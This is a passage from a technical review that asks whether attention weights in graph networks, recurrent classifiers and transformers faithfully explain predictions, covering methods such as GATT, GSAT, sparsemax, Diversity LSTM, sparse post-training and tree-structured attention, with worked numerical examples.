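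Averaging several heads could make the ranking differ between strategies even if each head ranks them the same way every time. Suppose one head has r values of 2 for informal language and 0 for positive sentiment, and another head has the reverse. If the price proposal has a high p in the first head and a low p in the second, its weights on informal language are 0.88 and 0.40, which average 0.64. A strategy with the opposite p values has average weights of 0.36 on informal language and 0.64 on positive sentiment. The averages differ because each strategy has sharper weights in a different head.

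Joshi and colleagues report using two graph layers but not how many heads, and they describe the drawing without identifying its layer or head. The pattern could also come from the second layer, where the nodes are clusters of strategies. Computing rⱼ for every strategy in every head of the trained network would settle this. If the first layer's input vectors encode only the type of strategy, these values are the same in all conversations, and 21 numbers per head would give the complete ranking. A drawing of one negotiation would then mostly show a general property of the network.

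### Edges used at several depths

Most graph networks have two or more layers, each with its own weight for every edge, so an edge can affect a prediction more than once. Graph convolution is a simpler relative of graph attention, without learned weights on edges. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) proved in *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models* that, because of this repeated effect, the output of a graph convolution network with more than one layer is not a linear function of the edges, even for very small changes. A list with one score per edge can therefore only approximate what the network does.

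Shin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, developed a better approximation called GATT. It starts from a computation tree whose root is the node that the network is classifying. The root's children are that node and its neighbours, whose vectors the last layer combined. Their children are the nodes that the previous layer combined, and so on down to the input. The same edge can appear in several places in the tree.

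GATT finds every occurrence of an edge, multiplies its weight there by all the weights on the path up to the root, and adds the results:

score(e) = Σ over occurrences of e ( weight of e × product of the later weights on the path )

In an example from Shin and colleagues, a two-layer network classifies node 27 and uses the edge from node 40 to node 27 once in each layer. The edge's weight is 0.25 in the last layer. Its weight is 0.9 in the first layer, but there the edge only contributes to an intermediate vector of node 27, which the last layer weights by 0.25. The edge's score is therefore 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.475.

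Earlier studies usually averaged an edge's weights over the layers, which here gives 0.575. Averaging is more misleading for distant edges. The edge from node 70 to node 40 can affect node 27 only through the first layer. If its weight is 0.9 in both layers, its average is 0.9, well above the direct edge's, but its GATT score is 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225. The average includes the second-layer weight, which helps update node 40's final vector, but that vector isn't used to classify node 27.

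### How well GATT predicts the effect of an edge

Shin and colleagues tested both methods on seven datasets, most of them networks of linked documents. For 100 random nodes in each dataset, they took each edge that could affect the node's classification and set its attention score before the softmax to zero wherever the edge occurred. They preferred this to deleting the edge because deletion can create inputs unlike the training data. They measured how much the probability of the predicted label fell and correlated the drop with the edge's attribution score. The table gives the correlations for networks with two layers and one head.

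| Dataset | GAT, GATT | GAT, average | GATv2, GATT | GATv2, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Citeseer | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Pubmed | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Arxiv | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| Cornell | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Texas | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Wisconsin | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

For original graph attention (GAT), the correlations are high, but averaging the same weights loses most of the information. Three-layer networks gave similar results. For GATv2, even GATT hardly predicts the size of the drop, though it is much better at identifying edges whose reduction changes the predicted label. In two-layer GATv2 networks, GATT ranks an edge that changes the label above one that doesn't between 73 and nearly 100 per cent of the time (50 per cent is chance).

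The weights were therefore less informative about confidence in GATv2, the network whose attention can depend on the attending node. The test may be partly responsible, because it sets an edge's score to zero, which does not make its weight zero. In the negotiation example, setting the price proposal's highest score from 3 to 0 cuts the weight from 0.67 to 0.09. For informal language, raising the highest score from −0.2 to 0 increases the weight from 0.40 to 0.45. Original graph attention shrinks negative scores, which limits such increases. GATv2 applies LeakyReLU before the final sum, so its scores can be strongly negative, and setting one to zero may greatly strengthen an edge that the experimenter meant to weaken. This explanation is untested, but repeating the experiment with deleted edges would check it.

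It is also unclear how much of GATT's success comes from attention. Shin and colleagues tested a version that sums an edge's weights over all its occurrences without multiplying along the path. On Cora, with two layers, that alone raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.77, close to the full method's 0.85. On Pubmed, with three layers, it reached only 0.42, against 0.85 for the full method, so the multiplication matters more in deeper networks. But how often an edge occurs and how near it is to the root depend on the graph, not the learned weights. Applying the same formula with equal weights for all neighbours would show what attention adds.

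Shin and colleagues also used artificial graphs for which the correct explanation is known. In one, some nodes are infected, and the correct explanation is the path from an infected node to the target. With three-layer GAT, GATT ranked an edge on that path above an edge off it 99.8 per cent of the time, compared with 87.9 per cent for averaging. With GATv2, the figures were 86.3 and 47.2 per cent. These results show agreement with the designers' explanation, but a network might reach its prediction by another route.

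GATT still leaves out the length and direction of the value vectors, which Kobayashi and colleagues found to matter in BERT. Applying it to DialoGraph would also require extra factors for the pooling step, because a strategy reaches the second layer only as part of a cluster.

### When small changes to a graph alter the weights

In *Faithful Interpretation for Graph Neural Networks*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) examined whether attention weights stay the same when a graph changes slightly. They regard weights that shift under such changes as unfaithful. They attached extra edges and new neighbours to a few nodes and compared the network before and after. On Amazon-Photo, a graph of products, the weights of an ordinary GAT shifted nearly five times as far as those of their proposed version.

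But the GAT's predictions also got much worse, with F1 falling from 0.82 to 0.24. When a network's predictions change that much, a faithful explanation should change too. *Probing GNN Explainers* (Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju, 2021) uses a more suitable definition of stability, which considers only small changes that leave the prediction the same.

The remedy, FGAI (faithful graph attention-based interpretation), trains replacement weights to satisfy four conditions:

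- The highest-ranked neighbours are mostly the same as under the original weights.
- They remain mostly the same when small disturbances alter the new weights.
- The predictions stay close to the original network's.
- The predictions also change little under such disturbances.

During training, the method searches for the most harmful disturbance within a fixed limit and penalises its effect. On Amazon-Photo, F1 was 0.87 before the graph changed and 0.86 after. Layer normalisation, a standard way of rescaling vectors, also kept the weights steady, but its F1 was only 0.44 even on the unaltered graph.

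None of the four conditions requires that high-weight neighbours matter to the prediction. Hu and colleagues tested this separately by deleting up to half of the edges, starting with either the highest weights or the lowest. Ordinary attention passed on unaltered graphs, where deleting high-weight edges did more damage than deleting low-weight ones. On the altered graph, deleting low-weight edges improved the predictions of ordinary GAT and GATv2, so those edges must together have been harming the predictions considerably. With FGAI, deleting high-weight edges still did more damage, which supports its claim to faithfulness better than the stability figures do.

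The problem is relevant to DialoGraph because its strategy labels come from rules, and one wrong label adds a node with edges to every strategy in later turns. This is similar to the changes Hu and colleagues made.

### Training a network to drop uninformative edges

Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, tried to build the explanation into the network. They consider ordinary graph attention a poor guide to what matters, partly because it produces several weights for every edge, with no obvious way to combine them. Their method, graph stochastic attention (GSAT), learns a single probability for each edge.

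One part of the network, the extractor, reads the whole graph and assigns each edge a probability p between 0 and 1. During training, the network keeps each edge with probability p and drops it otherwise, then predicts the label from the edges that remain. Training minimises

L = −log P(label | kept edges) + β KL( P(kept edges | graph) ‖ Q )

The first term rewards correct predictions. The second penalizes letting information through. Q is a reference distribution that does not depend on the particular graph, and β sets the size of the penalty. If Q keeps every edge with probability 0.5, an edge with p = 0.5 has no penalty and an edge with p = 0.99 has a penalty of about 0.64. The network should therefore assign high probabilities only to edges that help it predict the label, and those edges are the explanation.

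The probabilities need not sum to one, so a graph can have many important edges or none. Each edge has the same probability in every layer, which avoids the problem GATT was designed to solve. Over eight datasets, Miao and colleagues report improvements of up to 20 per cent in finding the known relevant parts of a graph and up to 5 per cent in prediction accuracy. The first figure measures agreement with a known pattern, such as a chemical group that gives a molecule a certain property, not what the network relied on.

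*Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) describes a theoretical loophole in the information bottleneck, the principle behind GSAT. An explanation can satisfy the principle by encoding the label while being otherwise independent of the graph. For example, an extractor that works out from a whole negotiation whether the seller will get a good price could keep a greeting edge for every good outcome and a hedging edge for every bad one. The rest of the network could learn this code and predict perfectly, and the greeting would wrongly appear to be the reason for predicting a good price. The argument does not show that GSAT networks learn such codes in practice, but it means that the training objective alone cannot guarantee a faithful explanation.

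### Are self-explaining graph networks faithful?

GSAT is one of the self-explaining graph networks, which produce an explanation along with each prediction. Their designers often say that the design makes these explanations faithful. Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, tested several of these networks with different measures and found limitations in both the networks and the measures. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, proved that on some tasks the explanations can have zero faithfulness. They propose adding a second channel to the network so that not every explanation has to be a part of the graph.

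A subgraph is a poor explanation when the decision depends on a total. If a network predicts a good deal whenever a negotiation contains more than ten offers, no particular offer is the reason, and highlighting one would hide the rule.

Other recent tests are more favourable to attention. *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) compares attention weights with GNNExplainer and GraphMask, two methods that explain a network after training. GNNExplainer was the most faithful in ordinary networks. When training also rewarded the network for concentrating its attention on fewer neighbours, attention became more faithful than any other combination of explanation method and training. The faithfulness of attention weights can therefore depend on how the network was trained.

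*Interpretable Hypergraph Learning via Neural Additive Models* (2026) reports an erasure test on a network for hypergraphs, in which one edge can join more than two nodes. On the NTU2012 dataset, removing the neighbour with the largest learned weight lowered the predicted probability 12.2 times as much as removing a random neighbour. For the top ten neighbours the ratio was 3.0, because ten removals already produce most of the possible effect. The effect was weaker on the Pokec dataset but still significant. This is good evidence that the weights find influential neighbours in that network. However, the case is favourable because an additive model sums separate contributions by design, unlike ordinary graph attention.

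Methods that explain a network from outside are not reliably faithful either. Agarwal and colleagues compared such methods on nine datasets and found that randomly chosen edges sometimes scored as well or better on faithfulness. *Concept Graph Convolutions* (2026) still described it as contested whether attention provides valid explanations.

### What the graph itself contributes

Unlike ordinary self-attention, a network with two graph attention layers guarantees that a node three or more edges away cannot affect the target node's vector. In a dialogue graph that joins each turn only to the turn it answers, this could rule out most of a long conversation as an influence on a given turn, provided that no separate text encoder carries the same information. The guarantee rules out almost nothing in DialoGraph, which connects nearly every pair of strategies.

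This evidence doesn't suggest that the graph makes attention weights more faithful among connected nodes. Plain averages of graph attention predicted the effect of an edge poorly, and the results improved when researchers followed the weights through the layers or changed the training. Both methods can also be used with transformers. For a dense graph like DialoGraph's, the benefit is mainly that the units have names, which a transformer's units could have too.

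## Does sparse or specially trained attention explain better?

If ordinary attention weights are poor explanations, researchers can change the attention and see whether the explanations improve. They can make most of the weights exactly zero, which leaves only a few to interpret. They can also train the model so that each weight applies to a vector that still represents one word, or so that large weights fall on words that people consider relevant.

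### How sparsemax produces zeros

Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero to a finite score, because the exponential of any finite number is positive. Sparsemax, a replacement that Martins and Astudillo proposed in 2016, chooses the weights that lie closest to the scores themselves:

minimise Σⱼ (αⱼ − sⱼ)², with every αⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ αⱼ = 1

The solution subtracts one threshold τ from every score and replaces negative results with zero:

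αⱼ = max(sⱼ − τ, 0)

The value of τ is whatever makes the weights sum to one. Suppose three earlier turns have scores of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.2. Their exponentials are 4.48, 2.72 and 1.22, so softmax gives weights of 0.53, 0.32 and 0.15. For sparsemax, τ is 0.75, so the weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

Sparsemax gives zeros only when the scores are far enough apart. Scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 all keep a positive weight, while a score that leads the next one by 1 or more takes all the weight. A variant called sparsegen makes the required gap adjustable through a parameter λ below 1. Its simplest form divides the scores by 1 − λ before applying sparsemax. With λ = 0.5, scores of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.2 become 3.0, 2.0 and 0.4, which changes the weights from 0.75, 0.25 and 0 to 1, 0 and 0.

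### What a zero weight rules out

A zero weight removes a vector from the weighted sum, but the word at that position may already have influenced the other vectors. For example, if a classifier reads "the flat was not cheap", its encoder may combine "not" with "cheap" in the vector at the last position. Attention can then give that position a weight of 1 and "not" a weight of 0, even though deleting "not" would reverse the prediction. This happened in Pruthi and colleagues' BiLSTM, which still used pronouns after the researchers had set the pronouns' weights to zero.

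In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested whether sparse weights identify influential words. They trained BiLSTMs and small transformers on IMDb film reviews, shorter SST reviews and newsgroup posts, then compared the attention weights with gradients. They calculated gradients both for the hidden vectors entering the attention layer and for the original words. The table gives the average rank correlations (Kendall's tau) on IMDb.

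| Model | Hidden vectors, softmax | Hidden vectors, sparsemax | Words, softmax | Words, sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Transformer | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

Sparse attention weights matched the importance of the hidden vectors very closely, and much better than they matched the importance of the input words. The match with the hidden vectors is partly arithmetic, since a vector with zero weight adds nothing to the sum and so ranks last in both weight and importance. The match with the words varied by dataset. On SST, the BiLSTM's correlation between attention weight and word importance rose from 0.25 to 0.45 with sparsemax.

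Meister and colleagues also measured how evenly the input words influenced each hidden vector, from 0 (only one word did) to 1 (all did equally). The averages ranged from 0.46 to 0.93, so a hidden vector rarely represented a single word. Sparsemax changed the averages little. On IMDb, for example, the BiLSTM averaged 0.71 with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax.

Another of their experiments suggests that the encoder can adapt to whatever attention weights it gets. They trained models to have attention weights as different as possible from a BiLSTM's original ones. When they started from the original model's parameters, accuracy on IMDb fell from 0.90 to 0.76, but a model trained from scratch with equally different attention weights still reached 0.90. Its encoder had presumably learned to move the useful information to the positions with the highest weights.

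Meister and colleagues conclude that sparsity may make attention less suitable as an explanation. One of their arguments is doubtful, because they say that the importance of words became more spread out as the weights became sparser, but the negative correlations they report imply the opposite. They also mention that Treviso and Martins found in 2020 that sparse attention helped with the measure of explanation Treviso and Martins used. The survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) summarises the result as a loss of plausibility, but Meister and colleagues did not ask people to judge any explanations. Their experiments support the narrower conclusion that making the weights sparse does not reliably reveal which words mattered when the encoder has already mixed them.

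### Making the hidden vectors less alike

Several groups tried to fix the encoder instead. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, started from the observation that weights hardly matter if the vectors they multiply are nearly the same. If two words have the vectors (1.0, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.0), weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give a sum of (0.99, 0.91), and swapping the weights gives (0.91, 0.99). With the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same swap changes the sum from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9).

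Mohankumar and colleagues measured this similarity by conicity, the average cosine between each hidden vector and the mean of all of them. In ordinary recurrent classifiers it ranged from 0.43 to 0.77. On IMDb it was 0.69, against 0.08 for vectors pointing in random directions. They tried two remedies. The Orthogonal LSTM subtracts from each new hidden vector the part that points along the mean of the earlier ones. The Diversity LSTM keeps the usual design but adds a penalty to training:

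L = −log P(label) + λ × conicity

On IMDb, the Orthogonal LSTM lowered conicity to 0.18 and the Diversity LSTM lowered it to 0.08. Accuracy fell from 89.5 per cent to 88.7 per cent with the Orthogonal LSTM and 88.5 per cent with the Diversity LSTM.

To test faithfulness, the researchers removed hidden vectors in order of attention weight until the prediction changed, and compared this with removing them in random order. They report that the new models' weights ranked the hidden vectors more precisely and agreed better with gradients, and that shuffling the weights affected predictions more. But removing a hidden vector is not the same as removing a word, because neither remedy requires a vector to represent the word at its own position. Two vectors can point in different directions while both carry information from elsewhere in the sentence.

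Another possible explanation for the improvement is that on some datasets the Diversity LSTM had largely stopped combining words, which may have made its weights easier to interpret. It was about as accurate as a simple network that reads each word separately, scoring 88.5 per cent against the simple network's 88.3 on IMDb and 80.0 against 80.1 on SST, so it gained almost nothing from context on these datasets. This explanation doesn't apply to every dataset, since on Yelp reviews the Diversity LSTM scored 95.4 per cent and the simple network 92.9.

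People preferred the Diversity LSTM's heat maps to the ordinary model's in 62 to 99 per cent of examples, depending on the dataset. One reason may be that ordinary attention often gave a lot of weight to punctuation. In Yelp reviews, punctuation made up 11.0 per cent of the tokens but received 28.6 per cent of the attention. Those weights may have been faithful even though they look wrong, if the ordinary model stored a summary of the sentence at the full stop, as Mohankumar and colleagues suspect.

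### Tying each vector to its word

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, addressed the link between vectors and words directly. A classifier has no reason to preserve a word's identity once it has extracted what it needs for the label. Their most direct remedy, tying, penalises the distance between each hidden vector hₜ and the input vector eₜ of the same word, averaged over the T words:

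(δ / T) Σₜ ‖hₜ − eₜ‖²

Here δ sets the strength of the penalty. Another remedy is to hide 15 per cent of the words and train the encoder to predict both those words and the label.

In their main test, they shuffle the trained weights and measure how far F1 falls. The table gives the original F1 and the drop in percentage points for models with additive attention.

| Dataset | Ordinary model | With tying | With hidden words |
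|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 (−5.0) | 83.5 (−18.0) | 82.8 (−15.6) |
| AG News | 95.9 (−3.9) | 95.0 (−14.6) | 95.2 (−6.6) |
| IMDb | 88.3 (−13.4) | 87.1 (−43.3) | 87.5 (−26.5) |

Tying made the predictions three to four times as sensitive to shuffling and lowered F1 by about one point. Attaching the input vectors to the hidden vectors had almost no effect.

To see why, Tutek and Šnajder passed each hidden vector through the final layer on its own. In the ordinary AG News model, a single position gave the predicted label an average probability of 0.89. Nearly every position alone predicted the same label as the whole text, so moving the weights between positions made little difference. With tying, the average fell to 0.62, which suggests that neutral words had become more neutral.

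This explains much of the early evidence against attention, but greater sensitivity to the weights doesn't show that the word with the largest weight decided the label. Some of the large falls may also come from a general shift in the scores. On anaemia cases, equal weights reduced one tied model's F1 from 91.0 to 0, so it no longer identified any positive case correctly. Such a shift could cause this even if the model still distinguished some patients from others.

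Tutek and Šnajder also call weights faithful if they fall on words a human reader considers relevant, which Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. They did not delete words to check which ones the model used. In a preliminary experiment on IMDb, shuffling the weights lowered the tied model's F1 by 21.3 points with three recurrent layers, compared with 43.3 points with one, so the benefit may shrink in deeper networks.

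### Adding a score for each word

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, did delete words from the input. Their method, task-specific scaling, learns a number s for every word in the vocabulary and includes it in the weighted sum:

o = Σᵢ αᵢ s(xᵢ) hᵢ

The attention weight αᵢ depends on the context, while s(xᵢ) depends only on the word. Chrysostomou and Aletras removed words in order of importance until the label changed. The table shows the average share of words removed, so lower is better. It covers five datasets and five encoders, including BERT, and uses the simplest version of the scaling.

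| Words ranked by | Additive attention | With scaling | Dot-product attention | With scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Gradient of the weight | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Weight × gradient | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.21 |

Scaling nearly halved the number of removals for the rankings that use gradients, but reduced it only slightly for the raw weights. With additive attention, removing the single word with the largest raw weight even changed fewer labels after scaling, 7.3 per cent instead of 8.4.

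A likely reason is that s in the formula, like the length of a value vector, can cancel or outweigh the attention weight, and a heat map of α leaves it out. The gradient with respect to α takes s into account, so the gradient rankings can benefit from the information s adds.

Chrysostomou and Aletras also report that weight × gradient with scaling needed fewer removals to change the model's label than three standard attribution methods in 40 of 50 comparisons. But they computed the attribution scores on models without scaling, and scaling usually improved those methods too. A model whose label changes sooner may also be easier to disturb in general, which a random baseline like Basu and Chakraborty's would reveal.

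### Training attention on human annotations

Another option is to show the model which words people would use as evidence. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, studied sentences in which one party expresses an opinion about another, or helps or harms it. In "I respect my collaborator", annotators had marked "respect" as the evidence for a positive opinion. The researchers penalized the model when its attention weights diverged from a target that spread the weight evenly over the marked words.

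They measured faithfulness by masking each word in turn to find the one whose absence most lowered the model's confidence, then checking where that word ranked by attention weight. On the GFBF dataset, where the marked passages averaged fewer than two words, the most influential word had an average rank of 8.46 in the ordinary model and 2.02 after training when the prediction was correct. A hundred annotated examples were enough for nearly all of this gain. Accuracy at telling helpful from harmful relations rose from 80.4 to 88.7 per cent.

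On the other dataset, MPQA, the training also improved accuracy. Crowd workers preferred the trained weights in 34.7 per cent of comparisons and the ordinary ones in 18.0 per cent, and the rest were ties. But the most influential word ranked only about seventeenth by attention on average, and the words ranked above it held 68.8 per cent of the attention. Zhong and colleagues expected 50 per cent by chance, so they concluded that the weights were plausible but not faithful.

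The 50 per cent baseline is right for nearly even weights but too low for concentrated ones. If one word in ten has a weight of 0.91 and the others have 0.01 each, an average of more than 80 per cent of the total weight ranks above a word picked at random. The MPQA weights may therefore have contained some information. An average rank of seventeenth is still little help in finding the decisive word, and the crowd workers' preference did not reveal this.

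Zhong and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the annotations. The marked passages in MPQA averaged more than four words and included words the model might not need, such as "over" in "dissatisfaction over". Training on human annotations can make attention more faithful when annotators mark the words the model needs, but the heat map alone doesn't show whether it has done so.

### Does trained attention close the gap?

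Diederich (2025), in *Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs*, makes a stronger claim. He fine-tuned GPT-2 on a book while penalising attention between different blocks of text, which he formed by grouping neighbouring tokens with similar vectors. The penalty in layer ℓ, counting from 0 to 11, has the strength

λ(ℓ) = (ℓ / 11)⁵

so it is almost absent in the early layers (0.02 in layer 5) and reaches 1 in the last. Perplexity rose by only 4 per cent, from 7.57 to 7.87. Diederich argues that because this training shapes the weights, and the model uses those weights to compute its predictions, "there is no gap between explanation and mechanism".

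Attention weights aren't necessarily faithful explanations just because a model uses them to compute its output and a training penalty shaped them. Every attention model computes its output with its attention weights, and Pruthi and colleagues used a training penalty to produce weights that hid their classifiers' reliance on gender.

A weight can be part of the computation without showing what the output depended on. Suppose earlier layers have copied a price from block C into the vectors of blocks A and B, so that each contributes 1.0 to a score before weighting. The last layer gives A a weight of 0.8 and B a weight of 0.2, and the result is 1.0. Any other split of the weight between A and B gives the same result. The network used both weights, but the score depended on the price in C, which got no weight in the last layer. Diederich's schedule barely restricts this kind of copying in the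 early layers.

His measurements don't show much localisation either. His fidelity score, the share of attention mass that respects the blocks, averaged 0.194, compared with 0.119 in the ordinary model and 0.509 when every layer had the full penalty. In his example sentence it was 0.62 in the first layer, which had no penalty, and 0.31 in the last. He interprets the low scores as useful flexibility, yet he also says that the final layers always use block-local attention. He says analysts could prove certain information flows impossible, but a soft penalty only discourages them.

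In the same example, about a neural network that detects something suspicious in a brain scan, 58.4 per cent of the final full stop's attention goes to the block "The neural network". Diederich takes this as evidence that the model bases its "safety decision" mainly on that block. But the block contains the first token, which is often an attention sink. The model is also only predicting the token after the full stop, not making a safety decision.

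Diederich acknowledges that his measures of attention do not directly assess interpretability. He proposes studies in which experts examine the patterns, which would test whether the patterns seem plausible to them. To test his claim itself, researchers could remove the block that receives the most attention and compare the effect with that of removing another block.

### Sparse attention throughout a transformer

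Many current models use sparse attention for speed, for example by letting each token attend only to a window of nearby tokens or to a fixed number of high-scoring ones. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, instead made attention sparse to simplify the explanation. They continued training two existing language models, GPT-2 and OLMo-7B, with a gate on every attention weight:

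oᵢ = Σⱼ gᵢⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ, where gᵢⱼ = 1 with probability σ(qᵢ · kⱼ) and 0 otherwise

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while holding the model's prediction loss close to its original level. In GPT-2, only 0.22 per cent of the attention connections remained, and the loss rose only from 3.48 to about 3.50. In OLMo, 0.44 per cent remained, and the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29.

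This differs from Meister and colleagues' BiLSTM, where the encoder could mix information from different words freely before the model applied the sparse weights. In a transformer, only attention moves information between positions. Making it sparse in every layer limits this mixing, so a researcher can trace the few paths by which a word's information could have reached the output.

A word at a position with a closed gate can still affect the attention weights, because the published formula includes closed positions in the softmax. Suppose three positions have scores of 1.0, −0.5 and −1.0, and only the first gate is open. The first position then has a weight of 0.74. If a different word at the second position lowers that position's score to −2.0, the weight on the first position rises to 0.84, even though the second gate is still closed.

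Draye and colleagues did test their explanations by intervention. They used activation patching, which runs a model on two prompts, such as one that calls for a certain name and one altered to call for another. Replacing a component's activity on the original prompt with its activity on the altered one shows how much that component matters to the model's preference for the right answer. They ranked the components this way, kept only the top ones, froze the rest, and looked for the smallest set that preserved 90 per cent of the preference.

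When GPT-2 had to copy a letter from an earlier sequence, the sparse model needed 9 attention heads and the original needed 61. Across all tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. In a separate analysis of how GPT-2 completes "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80 per cent of the effect of "large" on the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original. That analysis uses a linear approximation of the network, so it is weaker evidence than the patching.

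The patching experiments show that a small set of connections is nearly sufficient for these short tasks, but not that ranking words by attention weight is correct, because Draye and colleagues chose the components by the effects of interventions, not by their attention weights. For each model, they also reported whichever way of freezing components gave the smaller set.

The explanation also describes the retrained model rather than the original. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists the need to fine-tune a trained language model as the method's main drawback. A developer who wants to explain an existing chatbot's reply would have to deploy the sparse version or show that both versions reach their replies in the same way. Similar prediction loss isn't enough to show this. Draye and colleagues warn against treating their sparse circuits as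 complete explanations of what a model does.

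## Does attention forced into a tree learn discourse structure?

Structured attention constrains how the weights fit together, because each weight is the probability of one part of a larger structure. Making attention sparse only leaves fewer weights to interpret. Several groups used a tree over the sentences of a text as the structure, hoping that a model trained to predict something simple, such as the rating of a review, would also learn how the text is organised.

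### Choosing a structure instead of a position

An ordinary attention weight can be read as the probability of choosing one position. *Structured Attention Networks* (Kim, Denton and colleagues, 2017) replaced this with the choice of a whole structure. The network gives every possible structure a probability, and the weight of a part, such as the arc between two words, is the total probability of the structures that contain it.

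They tried two structures, a linear-chain conditional random field (CRF) and a dependency tree. The CRF marks each position as selected or not selected, and its scores for neighbouring pairs make it more likely to select runs of adjacent positions. In the dependency tree, every word except the root has exactly one parent.

The chain raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 12.6 to 14.6 when the model translated Japanese from single characters. The tree helped most on an artificial task that requires a tree, rewriting arithmetic formulas so that the operators stand between the numbers. On formulas nested four deep, the model with tree attention got through 64.5 per cent of the output before its first mistake, against 23.3 per cent with ordinary attention.

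On natural language inference the gain was much smaller, from 86.2 to 86.8 per cent. When Kim and colleagues first trained the tree layer on grammatically parsed sentences, accuracy was 86.5 per cent. That is only slightly lower, but it is no evidence that grammatically correct trees are the most useful for the task.

### Rhetorical Structure Theory

Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST), which William Mann and Sandra Thompson published in 1988, is the usual standard of comparison for whole texts. It divides a text into elementary discourse units, usually clauses, and joins neighbouring units into larger spans until one tree covers the text. Each join has a named relation, such as elaboration or contrast, and one side is usually more central to the writer's purpose.

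Suppose a buyer writes, "I like the bike, but the brakes are worn, so I can offer only $80." The text has three units. The first is a concession to the second, and together they give the reason for the third. These relations form a tree, which researchers often convert into a dependency tree, where the less central unit attaches to the more central one. In this example, the offer is the root, the worn brakes attach to the offer, and the compliment attaches to the worn brakes.

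*Unsupervised Learning of Discourse Structures using a Tree Autoencoder* (2020) explains that RST annotation is slow and expensive because annotators need linguistic training and must understand the whole document. A model that found discourse trees without annotations would be valuable.

### How the matrix-tree theorem produces attention weights

Liu and Lapata (2017), in *Learning Structured Text Representations*, built such a model for classifying documents. A BiLSTM turns each sentence into a vector, which the network splits into a semantic part e, which holds content, and a structure part d, which it uses only to compute attention. The score for sentence i being the parent of sentence j is

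fᵢⱼ = tanh(W₁dᵢ) · W₂ tanh(W₃dⱼ)

where the W's are learned matrices. Another learned formula scores each sentence as the possible root. After taking the exponential of every score, the network defines the weight of a tree as the score of its root multiplied by the scores of all its arcs.

Two sentences can form only two trees. Suppose the root scores, after exponentiation, are 2 for the first sentence and 1 for the second, and the arc scores are 3 from the first to the second and 1 from the second to the first. The tree with the first sentence as root has weight 2 × 3 = 6, and the other has weight 1 × 1 = 1. The arc from the first sentence to the second therefore has probability 6/7, and the reverse arc has probability 1/7.

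Listing the trees soon becomes impractical, because ten sentences allow a billion of them. The matrix-tree theorem gives their total weight as the determinant of one matrix with a row and a column for each sentence. In Liu and Lapata's version, the first row holds the root scores. In each later row, the diagonal entry is the total score of the arcs into that row's sentence, and the other entries are the negative scores of the arcs out of it. In the example, the rows are (2, 1) and (−1, 3), and the determinant is 2 × 3 − 1 × (−1) = 7, the combined weight of the two trees. The inverse of the same matrix is used to calculate the probability of every arc. For the arc from the first sentence to the second, this is 3 × 2/7 = 6/7.

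The tree requirement changes the weights. If the second sentence's parent were chosen independently, with a score of 1 for being a root and 3 for attaching to the first sentence, the first sentence would be its parent with probability 3/4. Requiring a valid tree raises that probability to 6/7, because the two sentences cannot both be roots or be each other's parents. Raising the second sentence's root score from 1 to 6 would then lower the probability from 6/7 to 1/2, even though the score for attaching to the first sentence is still 3.

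The network uses the arc probabilities as attention weights. It updates each sentence's vector with weighted sums over its possible parents and children, pools the results into one document vector, and predicts the label from that vector. Liu and Lapata then extracted a tree with the Chu-Liu-Edmonds algorithm, a standard method for finding the highest-scoring tree.

They reported that structured attention over both words and sentences improved accuracy on all four datasets. Accuracy on Yelp reviews was 68.6 per cent, compared with 67.7 for ordinary attention and 66.7 for no attention. On speeches from US House of Representatives debates, where the model predicts the speaker's vote, the figures were 76.5, 75.3 and 73.7.

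Liu and Lapata described the induced trees as "both interpretable and meaningful", mainly on the basis of examples. In a restaurant review, most of the arcs led from a sentence to one that elaborated on it. The document trees were shallow, with an average height between 1.5 and 3.6, which they attributed to short documents with simple discourse structures. They thought this was supported by the large share of trees without crossing arcs, 79.6 per cent on Yelp. But a tree in which every sentence attaches directly to one root also has no crossing arcs, so the figure does not distinguish a simple discourse structure from almost no structure.

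### Repeating the experiment

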